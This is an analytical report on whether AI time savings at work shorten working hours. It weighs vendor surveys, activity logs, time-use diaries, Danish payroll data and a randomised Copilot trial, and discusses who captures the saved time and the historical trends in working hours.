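Tasks borrowed from another occupation also tend to need more checking than familiar ones. According to Cailian Press, people asking about another occupation's work wrote prompts that were 20 characters shorter on average, gave more examples and background, and asked for checks slightly more often. They seemed more interested in getting the job done than in learning how to do it. OpenAI's phrase for this is to "borrow expertise". Someone who does this will struggle to tell a good result from one that only looks good.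 Chin and Richmond accept that specialists may remain critical for judgment and review, so even when a clerk can take over the writing, a specialist may still need to check it.

### Checking and repair

Workers lose part of the time AI saves to prompting it and to checking and repairing its work, even before they take on new tasks. The gross saving is the time saved before subtracting this work, and the net saving is what remains. The best-known attempt to measure both is the survey by Glean's Work AI Institute that reported savings of roughly 11 hours a week. It covered 6,000 people who do digital work in the United States, Britain and Australia (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI saves workers 11 hours, but botsitting eats gains*).

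Glean's *The Work AI Index 2026* (2026) found that 87% of these workers use AI, and that they spend 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", its word for giving AI the context it needs and for checking and fixing its output. That leaves 4.6 of the 11 hours saved. Carey's *Report Finds AI Is Saving Workers 12 Hours a Week* (2026) gives slightly better figures from the British edition. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reported on a survey of 3,200 business leaders by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. The survey found that 85% of employees save between one and seven hours a week but lose nearly 40% of that time to rework.

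| Survey | Hours saved | Hours of checking and repair | Hours left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glean, three countries | 11 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Carey on Glean's British edition | 12 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| The Next Web on Workday, top of the range | 7 | about 2.8 | about 4.2 |

Subtracting the 6.4 hours of botsitting from the 11 hours saved is correct only if the 11 hours are gross. If people had already allowed for botsitting when they answered, the net saving is 11 hours and the subtraction counts botsitting twice. Glean's summary doesn't make clear which figure people gave, but gross seems more likely. If the 11 hours were net, the work the average user now does with AI would take at least 17.4 hours a week without it (the 11 saved plus the 6.4 spent botsitting), which is over two-fifths of a full-time job.

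The national surveys have less of this problem. Bick, Blandin and Deming asked about a whole week's work, which includes time spent checking. The 2.2 hours a week saved by the average American user should therefore already account for at least the user's own checking, so subtracting botsitting would count that time twice.

By Glean's figures, AI users who cut their checking from 6.4 hours a week to three would keep eight of the 11 hours that AI saves them, enough for a four-day week. Better tools or training therefore seem a plausible route to a shorter week. But Glean sells software that supplies AI with a company's own information, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people lose a lot of time to missing context. Most broad surveys also find savings far below 11 hours, so reducing the checking would probably leave much less than eight hours in an ordinary workplace.

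Some people save time by not checking. In the same survey, 69% of AI users admitted to passing on work that they hadn't verified, didn't fully understand or couldn't confidently stand behind. This seems to save the sender time, but the recipient or a customer then has to find the mistakes. In a poll for Hubstaff, which sells employee time-tracking software, 53% of AI users said colleagues sent them AI work that needed substantial correction at least once a month. The poll, described in EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), also found that 45% spent an hour or more each week reviewing or fixing such work.

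If 45% of AI users spend at least an hour a week, the average across all users is at least 27 minutes, about a fifth of the 2.2 hours that American users save. The real loss could be smaller, because the two figures come from different surveys and people corrected their colleagues' work before AI too. It could also be larger, because many of the 45% presumably spend more than an hour.

Agents will probably make checking a bigger part of the job. Johnston and colleagues report that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. No lawyer can read 13 times as much, so either people are reading less carefully than they used to or most of the text is working material that nobody needs to read. The token count doesn't show which is true, but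 if it's the second, the agents may be saving a great deal of time.

### What workers report in polls

Evidence from one company and one chatbot's messages can't show how common this is. The polls from autumn 2026 cover many more workplaces, but nearly all their sponsors sell to employers, and the questions are often imprecise.

Hubstaff's survey is among the more useful because it covers what people did with the time they saved. The polling firm Pollfish surveyed 1,068 full-time American employees in computer-based jobs in October, and 79% used AI for work. Among AI users, 46% said their employer expected them to handle more after they started using it, and only 5% said their workload had gone down. About half presumably saw no change. Asked about the saved time, 26% said they put it into additional tasks, 39% said they finished work earlier, and 15% said little had changed.

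The 39% is better news for OpenAI than the coverage suggested. More people said they finished earlier than said they took on extra tasks, which is the opposite of what one might expect from the Berkeley study. It isn't clear whether they meant leaving at four o'clock or completing a report before lunch and starting on the next thing. Some of those who leave at four may also prefer not to tell their employer. Hubstaff's chief executive, Jared Brown, complained that AI gives time back to individuals but "most organizations aren't capturing it as capacity". Hubstaff sells software that employers might buy in the hope of capturing that time. It didn't weight the survey answers to match the workforce and had no records of output or workload to compare them with.

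A larger survey by Jabra, which makes headsets and video-meeting equipment, appears to show more task expansion. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 85% of more than 6,000 knowledge workers were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, while only 35% said any part of their work had shrunk. The first figure is unsurprising, since people had several types of work to choose from. The gap between the two is more informative, because people who work the same hours should have to spend less time on one thing when they spend more on another. Either many of them are working longer or faster, or people notice new work more readily than the loss of old work. The question covered all changes over the year, so AI is only one possible cause.

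Other surveys have similar findings but give less detail. Owl Labs, which makes cameras for meeting rooms, found that 57% of British employees said AI had increased the output expected of them (Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026)). PwC, a consulting firm that earns money from helping companies redesign work, found that AI is creating more work for many people (Hale's *'The real prize isn’t just doing more work; it’s redesigning work'* (2026)). Journal of Accountancy's *AI speeds up work but fails to deliver real business value* covers research in which organisations used saved time for a greater volume of work somewhat more often (31%) than for developing employees' skills (26%).

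*AI at Work* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, gives the most support to the idea that AI can free up a day a week. Among regular AI users, 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of frontline staff (white-collar employees who manage nobody) said they saved at least eight hours a week. BCG also found that frontline staff got the least guidance on how to use the saved time, and that more than half of them did not put it into strategic work. BCG treats this as a waste, but it could equally be an opening for a shorter week, because employers and unions could still agree to turn the unplanned time into leave.

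Together, the polls make it likely that a large minority of AI users, perhaps about half, face higher expectations at work. They give much less support to the stronger claim that new tasks take up all the time AI saves. When Hubstaff asked directly, only about a quarter of people said the saved time went to new tasks.

### When more work is welcome

Ranganathan and Ye's word "intensifies" makes the extra work sound like a burden, and Isarta's account of their study warns of poorer quality and burnout. But many people like having a broader job. Allwork.Space reported that in OpenAI's 2025 survey of workers at 100 companies, 75% said AI let them complete tasks they previously couldn't. A designer who can now change a web page without waiting a week for an engineer may be happier at the end of the day, even after doing more work and getting no time off.

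The new work may also be better. In Jabra's survey, 51% of people spent more time on strategic planning, 51% on analysis and 50% on creative work, compared with 40% on routine tasks. About 39% said AI had strengthened their sense of connection with colleagues, while 14% said it had weakened it. Jabra benefits when people hold more meetings, so it probably wants to report that work has become more collaborative. Still, these answers suggest that people aren't just doing more of the same work.

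Young employees may have the most to gain. Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, who work at OpenAI, began managing their own teams there at 24, though they seem to mean teams made up largely of AI. Their *The future of the firm* contrasts this with the usual start to a career, in which people spend years taking meeting notes before getting a broader remit. Two people at a leading AI company are hardly typical, but if AI takes over the notes and memos, employers elsewhere could give junior staff more interesting work sooner.

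The optimistic case is weakest on pay. Freelance work offers some support for it. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects combine more skills, have larger budgets and involve more hours. But projects that call for AI may simply be larger and more complicated than the rest, in which case AI didn't make them pay better. Freelancers can also charge for a bigger project, while a salaried employee who takes on a colleague's tasks earns the same until somebody agrees to a raise. If the job title stays the same, as OpenAI expects it often will, there may be no obvious moment to ask for one.

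Hale (2026) reported in *Workers don't mind if AI is making their employer more productive* that workers are generally willing to use AI as long as they get paid well. Someone who enjoys the new tasks and gets a raise for them has received one of the "efficiency dividends" OpenAI describes, and might reasonably prefer that to a four-day week.

But an employee can't spend the same saved hour on both new work and time off. A team that fills its saved time with more skilled and better-paid work will still be in the office on the fifth day, even if it enjoys the work. It is probably best to choose early, before the new tasks become routine. A designer who has tried coding twice can drop it without anyone noticing. But after the designer has made small changes to the web page for a year, the engineers will have stopped making them, and a manager planning a four-day week will have to count them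 as part of the designer's job.

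## Whether people who use AI work longer hours

The new tasks people take on with AI can fit into the time it has saved or make the working week longer. A team whose week has grown from 40 hours to 43 has to cut 11 hours, instead of eight, to reach a 32-hour week.

Researchers have used computer logs, time diaries, payroll records and polls to study whether people who use AI work longer hours. Some found increases of up to an hour and a half a day, others found no change, and a fair number of people say their workdays have become shorter. The researchers counted different things as work and compared different groups of people, which explains much of the disagreement.

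### Computer logs

The figure of 90 extra minutes a day comes from ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*, published at the end of October 2026. ActivTrak sells software that records what employees do on their computers. According to Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), ActivTrak analysed 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between 1 April and 25 September. The average workday span was 7.6 hours for non-users and 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users, depending on how much they used AI. The gap with non-users was therefore 48 minutes for the group of AI users with the shortest average span and 90 minutes for the group with the longest.

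A workday span is the time between a person's first and last recorded activity, including breaks. Someone who works from nine to five with an hour for lunch has a span of eight hours and does seven hours of work. Someone who starts at nine, stops at three to collect a child from school, and works again from 8:30 to ten in the evening has a span of 13 hours and may do less work.

Days like the second one seem to be common. *The 4-day workweek died at some point in the 2020s* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on an Owl Labs survey in which 74% of employees did some work on a typical Sunday. Owl Labs' chief executive thought many of them were making up time they had taken off on a Tuesday afternoon or a Thursday morning. If AI users are more likely than others to have jobs with this freedom, they will have longer spans even if they work the same number of hours.

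ActivTrak's after-hours figures also suggest that the gap in actual work is below 90 minutes. Heavy AI users worked 18 minutes more outside their scheduled hours each day than non-users, but the share of their workday outside those hours was almost the same (32.3% compared with 31.9%). If about a third of each group's work is after hours, 18 more minutes of it implies roughly 50 more minutes of work in total. This is a rough inference from averages. A third is also a surprisingly large share, so the recorded schedules may not match the hours people have agreed to work.

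ActivTrak's grouping would probably produce a gap in hours even if AI had no effect. Heavy users spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools over at least five sessions, regular users spent 10 to 45 minutes, and light users spent less than 10. Five sessions fit more easily into a nine-hour day than a six-hour one, so people who work long days are more likely to count as heavy users. Non-users probably include more part-time staff and more people who do some of their work away from a computer. Non-users' average span of 7.6 hours, including breaks, is short for a full-time office job.

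*AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (Sugue, 2026) says the analysis compared heavy, regular, light and non-users over the same months. It therefore did not compare the same people before and after they took up AI. Tech Times points out that employees who already worked long days may simply be more likely to adopt AI.

ActivTrak's earlier reports make this explanation more plausible. In March 2025, ActivTrak (2025) found that AI users' workdays were only eight minutes longer. AI's effect could have grown to between six and eleven times that size in a year and a half, especially as people moved from chatbots to agents, but the people being compared also changed. The share of employees using AI rose from 58% in the 2025 report to 80% in the 2026 edition. The fifth who don't use AI are likely to have unusual jobs, so comparing AI users with them gives weaker evidence of AI's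 effect.

The 2026 edition of that annual report covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations over three years, far more people than the October analysis. ActivTrak found that workdays had become shorter while productive hours rose by 5%. Williams (2026), in *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads*, describes the days as denser, with more collaboration and multitasking. Fortune (2026) reports that the average stretch of uninterrupted work became 9% shorter and quotes ActivTrak's conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads".

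That conclusion concerns workloads, and the same report found that working hours fell slightly. The share of employees using AI rose from 58% to 80%, so if AI had added even 48 minutes to each new user's day, the average day should have grown by about ten minutes. Something else may have shortened it by more than that, but ActivTrak's data support the claim that days became denser much better than the claim that they became longer.

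The October analysis also found evidence of denser work. Heavy users switched between applications about 15% more often than non-users, and their uninterrupted sessions averaged 37.8 minutes, compared with 48.2 minutes for light users. Software design explains some of the switching. People whose AI was built into their main application switched 0.6 times an hour, while those who used it in a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times an hour.

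### Time diaries

Diaries separate work from breaks because people report what they were doing as well as when. For the American Time Use Survey, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people to go through the previous day in 15-minute steps. Answering email at home in the evening counts as work even if it is unpaid. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the diaries of more than 124,000 people from 2004 to 2023 in *AI and the Extended Workday*, leaving out the technology sector.

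The diaries don't record whether people used AI, so Jiang and colleagues measured exposure instead, meaning how closely an occupation's tasks match what AI can do. For their main test, they used a ranking from other researchers, who had used a language model to judge which tasks ChatGPT could help people do better. They compared working hours in 2022 and 2023 because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. If hours rose more in highly exposed occupations than in others, ChatGPT might be the reason.

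Weekly work hours rose more in occupations higher on the 1-to-100 ranking, by an additional 0.075 hours for each step. Work therefore increased by 3.75 hours a week more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up than in one a quarter of the way up (50 steps at 0.075 hours each), while leisure fell by 3.85 hours more. This is a very large change in one year, equal to more than a tenth of the 35.2 hours a week that the average person in the sample worked. That average includes part-time workers and some unemployed people.

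The increase in hours may be too large for ChatGPT to explain. Even in spring 2026, only 39.2% of employed Americans had used AI for work in the past week. In 2023, the share of users was surely less than 39 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. But even with a gap that large, each user would have had to work almost ten extra hours a week to account for the increase, if only users' hours changed. People who didn't use ChatGPT may also have worked longer, for example because their managers came to expect more, but such expectations seem unlikely to have spread so far within a year.

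Chance may account for part of the result. Each person fills in the diary for a single day, and Jiang and colleagues multiply those hours by seven to get a weekly figure. Someone asked about a Sunday may be counted as working zero hours a week, while someone who worked 12 hours on a Tuesday is counted as working 84. The standard deviation is 30.4 hours, nearly as large as the average. The survey also interviews different people each year, so nobody reported their hours both before and after ChatGPT. The result is statistically significant, but the true effect could easily be much smaller.

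Exposed occupations may also have changed for other reasons. They are mostly office jobs, and in 2023 many employers called office staff back from home and hired less than they had after the pandemic. Jiang and colleagues account for anything that affected a whole industry or state in a given year, but they can't rule out something that affected, for example, a hospital group's accountants and not its nurses. However, the increase was larger in states where people had searched more for ChatGPT in December 2022, as one would expect if ChatGPT were the cause. It was also about twice as large in occupations where AI mainly helps people as in those where it mainly replaces them, although the difference was not statistically significant.

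Jiang and colleagues' second test covers all 20 years. They took about 9,000 of the most cited AI patents and had one of OpenAI's models score how closely each one matched the tasks of every occupation. People in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI worked 2.25 hours a week more than people in one at the 25th. When the researchers compared each occupation only with itself over time, the difference fell to 1.15 hours. So about half of the original gap arose because the more exposed occupations have long hours anyway. The remaining 1.15 hours is better evidence for an effect of AI, but most of those 20 years came before chatbots, and the patents cover technologies such as voice recognition and software for monitoring staff.

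Jiang and colleagues offer monitoring as one explanation for the longer hours. In jobs that could go remote in 2020, hours rose more where employers could use AI to direct and evaluate staff. They also found larger increases where a few employers dominate local hiring, so employees can't easily leave. Both findings suggest that AI's effect on hours depends on the employer as well as the technology.

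### Payroll records

The strongest evidence on paid hours comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly change early, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. Statistics Denmark linked each person's answers to monthly records of earnings and hours from before and after the release of ChatGPT.

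Humlum and Vestergaard followed the same people over time. They measured how chatbot users' hours changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and subtracted the change among similar people who didn't use chatbots. Because they compared changes in hours, someone who already worked long hours before ChatGPT doesn't make chatbot use look like the cause.

Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their hours, but their recorded hours and pay didn't measurably change. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction, which is 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. The smallest gap ActivTrak found between users and non-users was 48 minutes per day.

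The result also holds for daily chatbot users and for people who reported large time savings. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had no change in total hours compared with other workplaces. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that saved time will lead to a shorter week on its own. Most of these workers negotiate with their employer every year, so they had regular chances to trade some of the gain for time off. The estimates rule out that users converted the whole 3% into shorter paid hours, but not that they converted half of it.

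When Humlum and Vestergaard asked what people did with the saved time, 85% said they used some of it for other tasks in their job. About 30% spent more time on the task that AI had shortened, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. People could give more than one answer. AI created some of these other tasks. In workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users said the tools had given them extra work. Ten percent of the teachers who had never used a chatbot said the same, mostly because they had to deal with pupils who did.

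Pay is an unusually clear example of a selection effect. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar people who didn't use chatbots, and other users earned about 4% more. These gaps existed before ChatGPT was released and didn't grow afterwards, but a snapshot from 2024 would suggest that chatbots raise pay. ActivTrak's October analysis is the same kind of snapshot. If higher earners are quicker to take up AI, people who work longer hours may well be too, since higher earners often work longer hours.

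Employers report the hours in payroll records, however, so the records probably miss a salaried person's unpaid evening work. They probably also miss the early finish of someone who stops working at three on a Friday but stays logged in until five. The Danish data are therefore good evidence that chatbots didn't change the hours people were paid for, but much weaker evidence about the hours they worked. Jiang and colleagues' diaries would capture both the evening work and the early finish, so both studies could be right if the extra work was unpaid.

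That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Jiang and colleagues also found the increase among workers paid by the hour, at least in their 20-year comparison, and payrolls should record those workers' extra hours. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a Finnish study by Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen, which used records for the whole population and found no unusual change in the hours of exposed occupations. In Denmark, the 11 occupations accounted for a steady 20% of all recorded hours before and after ChatGPT. If their hours had risen by a tenth relative to everyone else's, their share would have risen to almost 22%.

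The Danish data cover early chat tools. Humlum and Vestergaard released a revised version of the paper in March 2026 with more on how jobs were changing, but the records still end in December 2024. About 80% of the users were using ChatGPT, and few people outside software had agents then. An agent that saves a day a week would put more pressure on hours and pay than a chatbot that saves 3% of working time. It could also lead people to work longer hours, if the Berkeley researchers are right that the ease of prompting leads people to work into the evening.

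### People who say their day is shorter

Some people do report shorter days. *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Nielsen for monday.com, which sells work management software. Of 350 British directors and senior managers, 43% said AI had reduced the time they spent working each day. The share was 40% in the United States, 38% in Australia and 29% in France.

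Over two-fifths is a substantial share of a group that tends to work long hours, but Ingham gives no figure for how much shorter the days were, so a reduction of ten minutes counts the same as one of two hours. The question was about working time rather than how long a task takes, so the answer is more relevant to a four-day week than most estimates of time saved.

It is less clear that their staff have gained anything. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) says in its headline that most normal workers don't agree. That may be true, but monday.com's survey can't confirm it because all 1,701 respondents were leaders. Other surveys find that senior people save more time than their staff. Directors can also shorten their own day by having AI draft something and asking someone else to finish it. And 83% of the British leaders said that speed of output had become more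 important in appraisals, which is unlikely to encourage their staff to finish work early.

The same leaders also reported new work. While 60% spent less time on administrative tasks such as emails and status updates, 44% spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output, and 55% said that finding and testing worthwhile uses for AI took more effort than it saved. Some of that 55% were almost certainly also among the 43% with shorter days, since the two groups could be separate only if nearly every leader belonged to one or the other. Perhaps the testing came first and the shorter days later.

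Ordinary knowledge workers were more positive in a poll for Zoom, the video-meeting company. *Your colleagues are saving so much time by using AI* (Royle, 2026) reports that 76% of those who used AI saved at least half an hour a day, and that most people were stepping away from their desks instead of taking on more tasks. Some ran errands or went to the gym. In Denmark, by contrast, fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. Improvements in the tools by 2026 may explain some of the difference. People may also be more willing to admit to taking time off in an anonymous poll than in a survey from the national statistics office. Zoom sells AI tools for meetings, so it has a reason to ask questions that make AI seem to free up time.

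ActivTrak's main figure measures the span from the start of a person's workday to the end, including breaks. Someone who works from nine to five has an eight-hour span even if they take a gym class at midday. If they answer a few messages at seven in the evening to make up for the class, the span grows to ten hours, though they may have worked less than usual that day. Some of the people with longer days in ActivTrak's logs could therefore be the same sort of people who tell Zoom that AI has given them time back.

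### Whether AI is the cause

The estimates are easier to compare as weekly figures, assuming a five-day week of 40 hours where the source gives a daily gap or a percentage:

| Study | Who is compared | Difference in weekly hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ActivTrak, October 2026 | AI users and other people in the same months | 4 to 7.5 longer, breaks included |
| Jiang and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations, 2022 and 2023 | 3.75 longer |
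| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users and non-users, each before and after ChatGPT | Less than 0.8 either way, paid hours only |

The estimated link between AI use and longer hours is smaller in studies that better account for differences that existed before AI. This would be expected if the long hours mostly came before the AI use. The pattern isn't conclusive, because the studies also differ in country, period and definition of work, and the Danish study has the narrowest definition.

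Several things could make busy people adopt AI early. People with too much to do have more reason to try a tool that might help. Employers may give the first licences to teams that are behind. Ambitious people may both work late and experiment with new software. But the busiest people could also adopt AI later because they don't have time to learn it. If so, a simple comparison between users and non-users would understate the effect of AI on hours.

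An experiment can avoid the problem by assigning the tool at random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment of this kind with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms. The tool, Microsoft's Copilot, was built into the applications they already used for email, meetings and writing. About 80% of those offered it used it. In the last three months, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours.

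This is the best evidence on cause, and it contradicts the idea that AI makes people work longer. Access to AI was assigned at random, so busy people were about equally common in the groups with and without it. The result also fits ActivTrak's finding that people with AI built into their main application switch between applications less than people who use it in a browser.

But the experiment lasted only six months and tested an early assistant that mainly helped with email, meetings and documents. Managers had little time to raise targets, and they could hardly raise them only for the randomly selected staff who had the tool. If a whole team gets the tool, its manager can ask everyone for more work. The Berkeley study is closer to that situation but had no comparison group. An experiment that gave AI to randomly selected teams and tracked their hours for a year or more could test whether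 higher targets eventually use up the two hours.

ActivTrak could probably get closer to an answer with the data it already has. Its annual report covers three years of activity, and many of its customers' employees must have started using AI in that time. Comparing each person's workday before and after they started would control for long-standing habits of starting early or finishing late. It wouldn't account for someone who took up AI because a big project had just begun, but it would be much more informative than comparing that person with a part-time colleague.

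### Official hours data

If AI were changing the hours of a large part of the workforce, national statistics might show it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers every month how many hours they pay for. In 2025 the average for private companies was a little over 34 hours a week, including part-time staff. This was slightly less than in 2022, but hours had been unusually long during the post-pandemic hiring boom, so the decline may have nothing to do with AI.

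If AI had a large effect on paid hours, the national average would have moved noticeably. If AI added 48 minutes a day, ActivTrak's smallest gap, to the paid hours of the 39.2% of workers who use it, the average would rise by about an hour and a half a week. If workers instead used all the time AI saved them in spring 2026 to work fewer paid hours, the average would fall by about 45 minutes a week. Smaller effects would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other economic changes, such as a rise in part-time work.

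The monthly figures, like the Danish records, can also miss differences in hours, because employers often report a standard week for salaried staff, who are most likely to use AI. Someone who works with AI every evening and someone who leaves at three on Fridays can both be recorded as working 40 hours. The time-use diaries that Jiang and colleagues analysed would be better evidence, since they include unpaid work and the Bureau collects them every year. Extending the comparison beyond 2023 would show whether the 3.75-hour jump persisted as more people took up AI or was peculiar to that year.

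## Who decides what happens to the time saved

Danish chatbot users saved time, but their paid hours stayed the same. In most workplaces, saved time shortens the working week only if the employer decides to use it that way. Employers and some employees have other uses for the time.

### Three uses for one gain

Suppose ten claims clerks at an insurer each work 40 hours a week and settle one claim an hour. An AI tool then makes them 25% more productive. The insurer can have them settle 500 claims a week instead of 400, settle the same 400 with eight clerks, or keep all ten and let each work 32 hours.

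| | Clerks | Hours each | Claims settled | Weekly wages | Wages per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 10 | 40 | 400 | $10,000 | $25 |
| More output | 10 | 40 | 500 | $10,000 | $20 |
| Fewer people | 8 | 40 | 400 | $8,000 | $20 |
| Four-day week | 10 | 32 | 400 | $10,000 | $25 |

The four-day week gives the whole gain to the clerks, while either of the other uses would cut wages per claim by a fifth. The insurer could also split the gain by having the ten clerks work 36 hours each. They would settle 450 claims, so the insurer would get 12.5% more work and the clerks would get half a day off. That might be easier to negotiate than a full day, although OpenAI's clause doesn't cover it.

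How a firm uses the time saved depends largely on whether it can sell more. A software company usually can, but an insurer can't unless lower premiums attract new customers. The insurer therefore has to choose between a shorter week and fewer clerks, and employing eight clerks instead of ten saves it $2,000 a week. So weak demand makes a four-day week more feasible but also makes layoffs more attractive.

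Whether a firm can afford a four-day week also depends on its competitors. If a rival insurer buys the same tool and cuts its wages per claim to $20, it can lower its premiums, and few customers will pay more to give another insurer's clerks Fridays off. Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, has argued that businesses can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours and can't pass the cost on to customers (Schawbel, 2026, *AI will not give you Fridays off*). For a firm that keeps its output constant, the first claim is wrong initially, because the firm pays the same wages for the same work, but it becomes right once rivals have cut their prices. A four-day week could therefore look affordable in a six-month pilot and become expensive two years later, when the whole industry has the same tools.

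Some costs depend on how many people a firm employs rather than on how long they work. Health insurance is a large one in the United States. If it costs $10,000 a year per clerk, insuring ten clerks costs $20,000 more than insuring eight. This would matter even if the clerks offered to take a pay cut. Ten people working 32 hours at $25 an hour earn $8,000 a week in total, the same as eight people working 40 hours, but the employer would still save $20,000 a year on insurance by having eight. Training and software licences sold per user have the same effect. On the other hand, dismissing two experienced clerks can mean severance pay now and recruitment costs later if claims increase.

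American overtime rules also give employers little reason to limit the hours of salaried staff. Equitable Growth's *Overworked America* (2016) reported that only 8% of full-time salaried workers earned below the threshold for overtime pay, a figure that is now ten years old. Some others qualified because of their job duties, but employers could ask most salaried staff to work unlimited extra hours without paying them more. Salaried office staff are among the heaviest users of AI, so employers can ask many of the people who save the most time to work a longer week for no extra pay.

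How much employees can get also depends on their options if the employer refuses. A programmer with three other job offers can ask for Fridays off, but a clerk who knows that eight people can now do the work of ten may just be relieved to keep the job. AI could weaken many employees' position in this way. In March, Altman acknowledged that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it, according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

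### Whether workers would choose time or money

Suppose the clerks have enough bargaining power to get the whole gain as a raise, from $25 an hour to $31.25. The raise affects how long they want to work in two ways. Each hour off now costs a clerk $31.25 in lost pay instead of $25, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But the clerk is also richer and can afford more free time, which is a reason to work less (the income effect). A clerk who stays at 40 hours takes the whole gain as money and earns $1,250 a week, while one who drops to 32 hours takes it all as time and still earns $1,000.

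Over the long run, the income effect has been slightly stronger. Boppart and Krusell (2016) found in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* that hours in the United States and other countries have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year, a rate that halves them in about 150 years. If hourly pay grew by about 2% a year over the same period, a 25% raise would have accompanied a fall from 40 hours a week to about 38. At the same ratio, hourly pay would have to reach about 2.6 times its current level before the week fell to 32 hours. This rough extrapolation suggests that people have taken most of their gains as money, whereas OpenAI's pilots would give them all of the gain as time.

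Few people can freely choose their hours, however, so they may not work the hours they want. A long-running German survey asks people how many hours they would like to work if their income changed accordingly. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) found that full-time employees in Germany worked an average of 42.7 hours a week in 2019 and wanted to work 37.5. More than two-thirds wanted fewer hours, even if it meant lower pay. Those who worked 50 hours or more wanted to cut more than ten hours. The results for Britain were similar, but in the United States a much larger share of workers wanted more hours.

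The American result suggests that many Americans would rather have a 25% raise, but it doesn't mean they would turn down a four-day week, because OpenAI's version comes with no loss of pay. Even at the same pay, not everyone wants a day off. Schawbel surveyed 3,000 employees in eight countries in 2018 and asked how many days they would work if their pay stayed the same. Four days was the most popular answer, but only 34% chose it, and 28% chose five.

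One reason people might work longer than they want to is what economists call a rat race. An employer who can't easily see how committed people are may judge them by their hours. A lawyer who would prefer to work 40 hours might then work 55 to avoid looking less committed than colleagues, who are staying late for the same reason. The lawyer could work less without looking lazier if the whole firm cut its hours by ten, but not by cutting back alone. Jarosch and colleagues cite evidence of this at law firms, though they don't test whether it explains the long hours in Germany.

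### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the richest countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. He imagined three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. He thought most people would still need some work to be content, and a short week would share what little remained as widely as possible.

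Keynes distinguished between absolute needs, which people feel regardless of what others have, and relative needs, which they can satisfy only by having more than others. He accepted that relative needs might have no limit. But he expected people to meet their absolute needs fairly soon and then prefer to spend their energy on things other than making money.

Keynes's forecast was about right on output but far too optimistic about working hours. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found that American output per person was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The average American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, then stopped falling. If it had kept falling at the 1930 to 1970 pace, it would have reached 32 hours around 2005, long before people used AI chatbots at work.

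Friedman considers several explanations. Social habits change slowly, but that doesn't explain why the week shrank by 30 hours and then stopped shrinking in the 1970s. Work has also become less unpleasant. About 45% of American workers were farmers or farm labourers in 1870, compared with about 1% today, and office workers may be less eager than farm workers to cut their hours. But Americans had been moving from farms to offices for decades before 1970.

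Friedman's preferred explanation is that most people's incomes began growing much more slowly. After inflation, median family income rose by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by only 0.3% a year over the next four decades, even though more families had two earners. Output per person kept rising, but a growing share of the income went to people near the top. Workers whose hourly pay has hardly risen can't work much less without losing income.

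This fits the timing well, and it suggests that AI could make the economy much richer without shortening most people's weeks, if the gains go mainly to shareholders and a few highly paid employees. But it can't be the whole explanation. By Friedman's own account, inequality has grown in almost all rich countries, and in some of them hours kept falling. Americans' long hours also predate the 1970s. *Working Hours* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) found that Americans have tended to work longer than Europeans since about 1900, after accounting for income, and that workers' power and inequality had about as much influence on hours before 1913 as after 1970.

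### Why hours fell more in some countries

In 1870, workers in most early-industrialising countries worked more than 3,000 hours a year, according to Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020). Annual hours have since fallen by nearly 60% in Germany, to less than 1,500, and by about 40% in Britain. Economist Writing Every Day's *The Decline of Working Hours, in the Long Run and Recently* (2023) puts the American decline at 43%, with little of it after the mid-20th century.

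The typical American schedule changed in large steps. Our World in Data quotes the economist Dora Costa's account of the first three schedules below, and the fourth is OpenAI's:

| Period | Typical schedule | Hours a week | Cut from the previous schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1880s | Six 10-hour days | 60 | |
| 1920 | Six 8-hour days | 48 | 20% |
| 1940 | Five 8-hour days | 40 | 17% |
| Proposed | Four 8-hour days | 32 | 20% |

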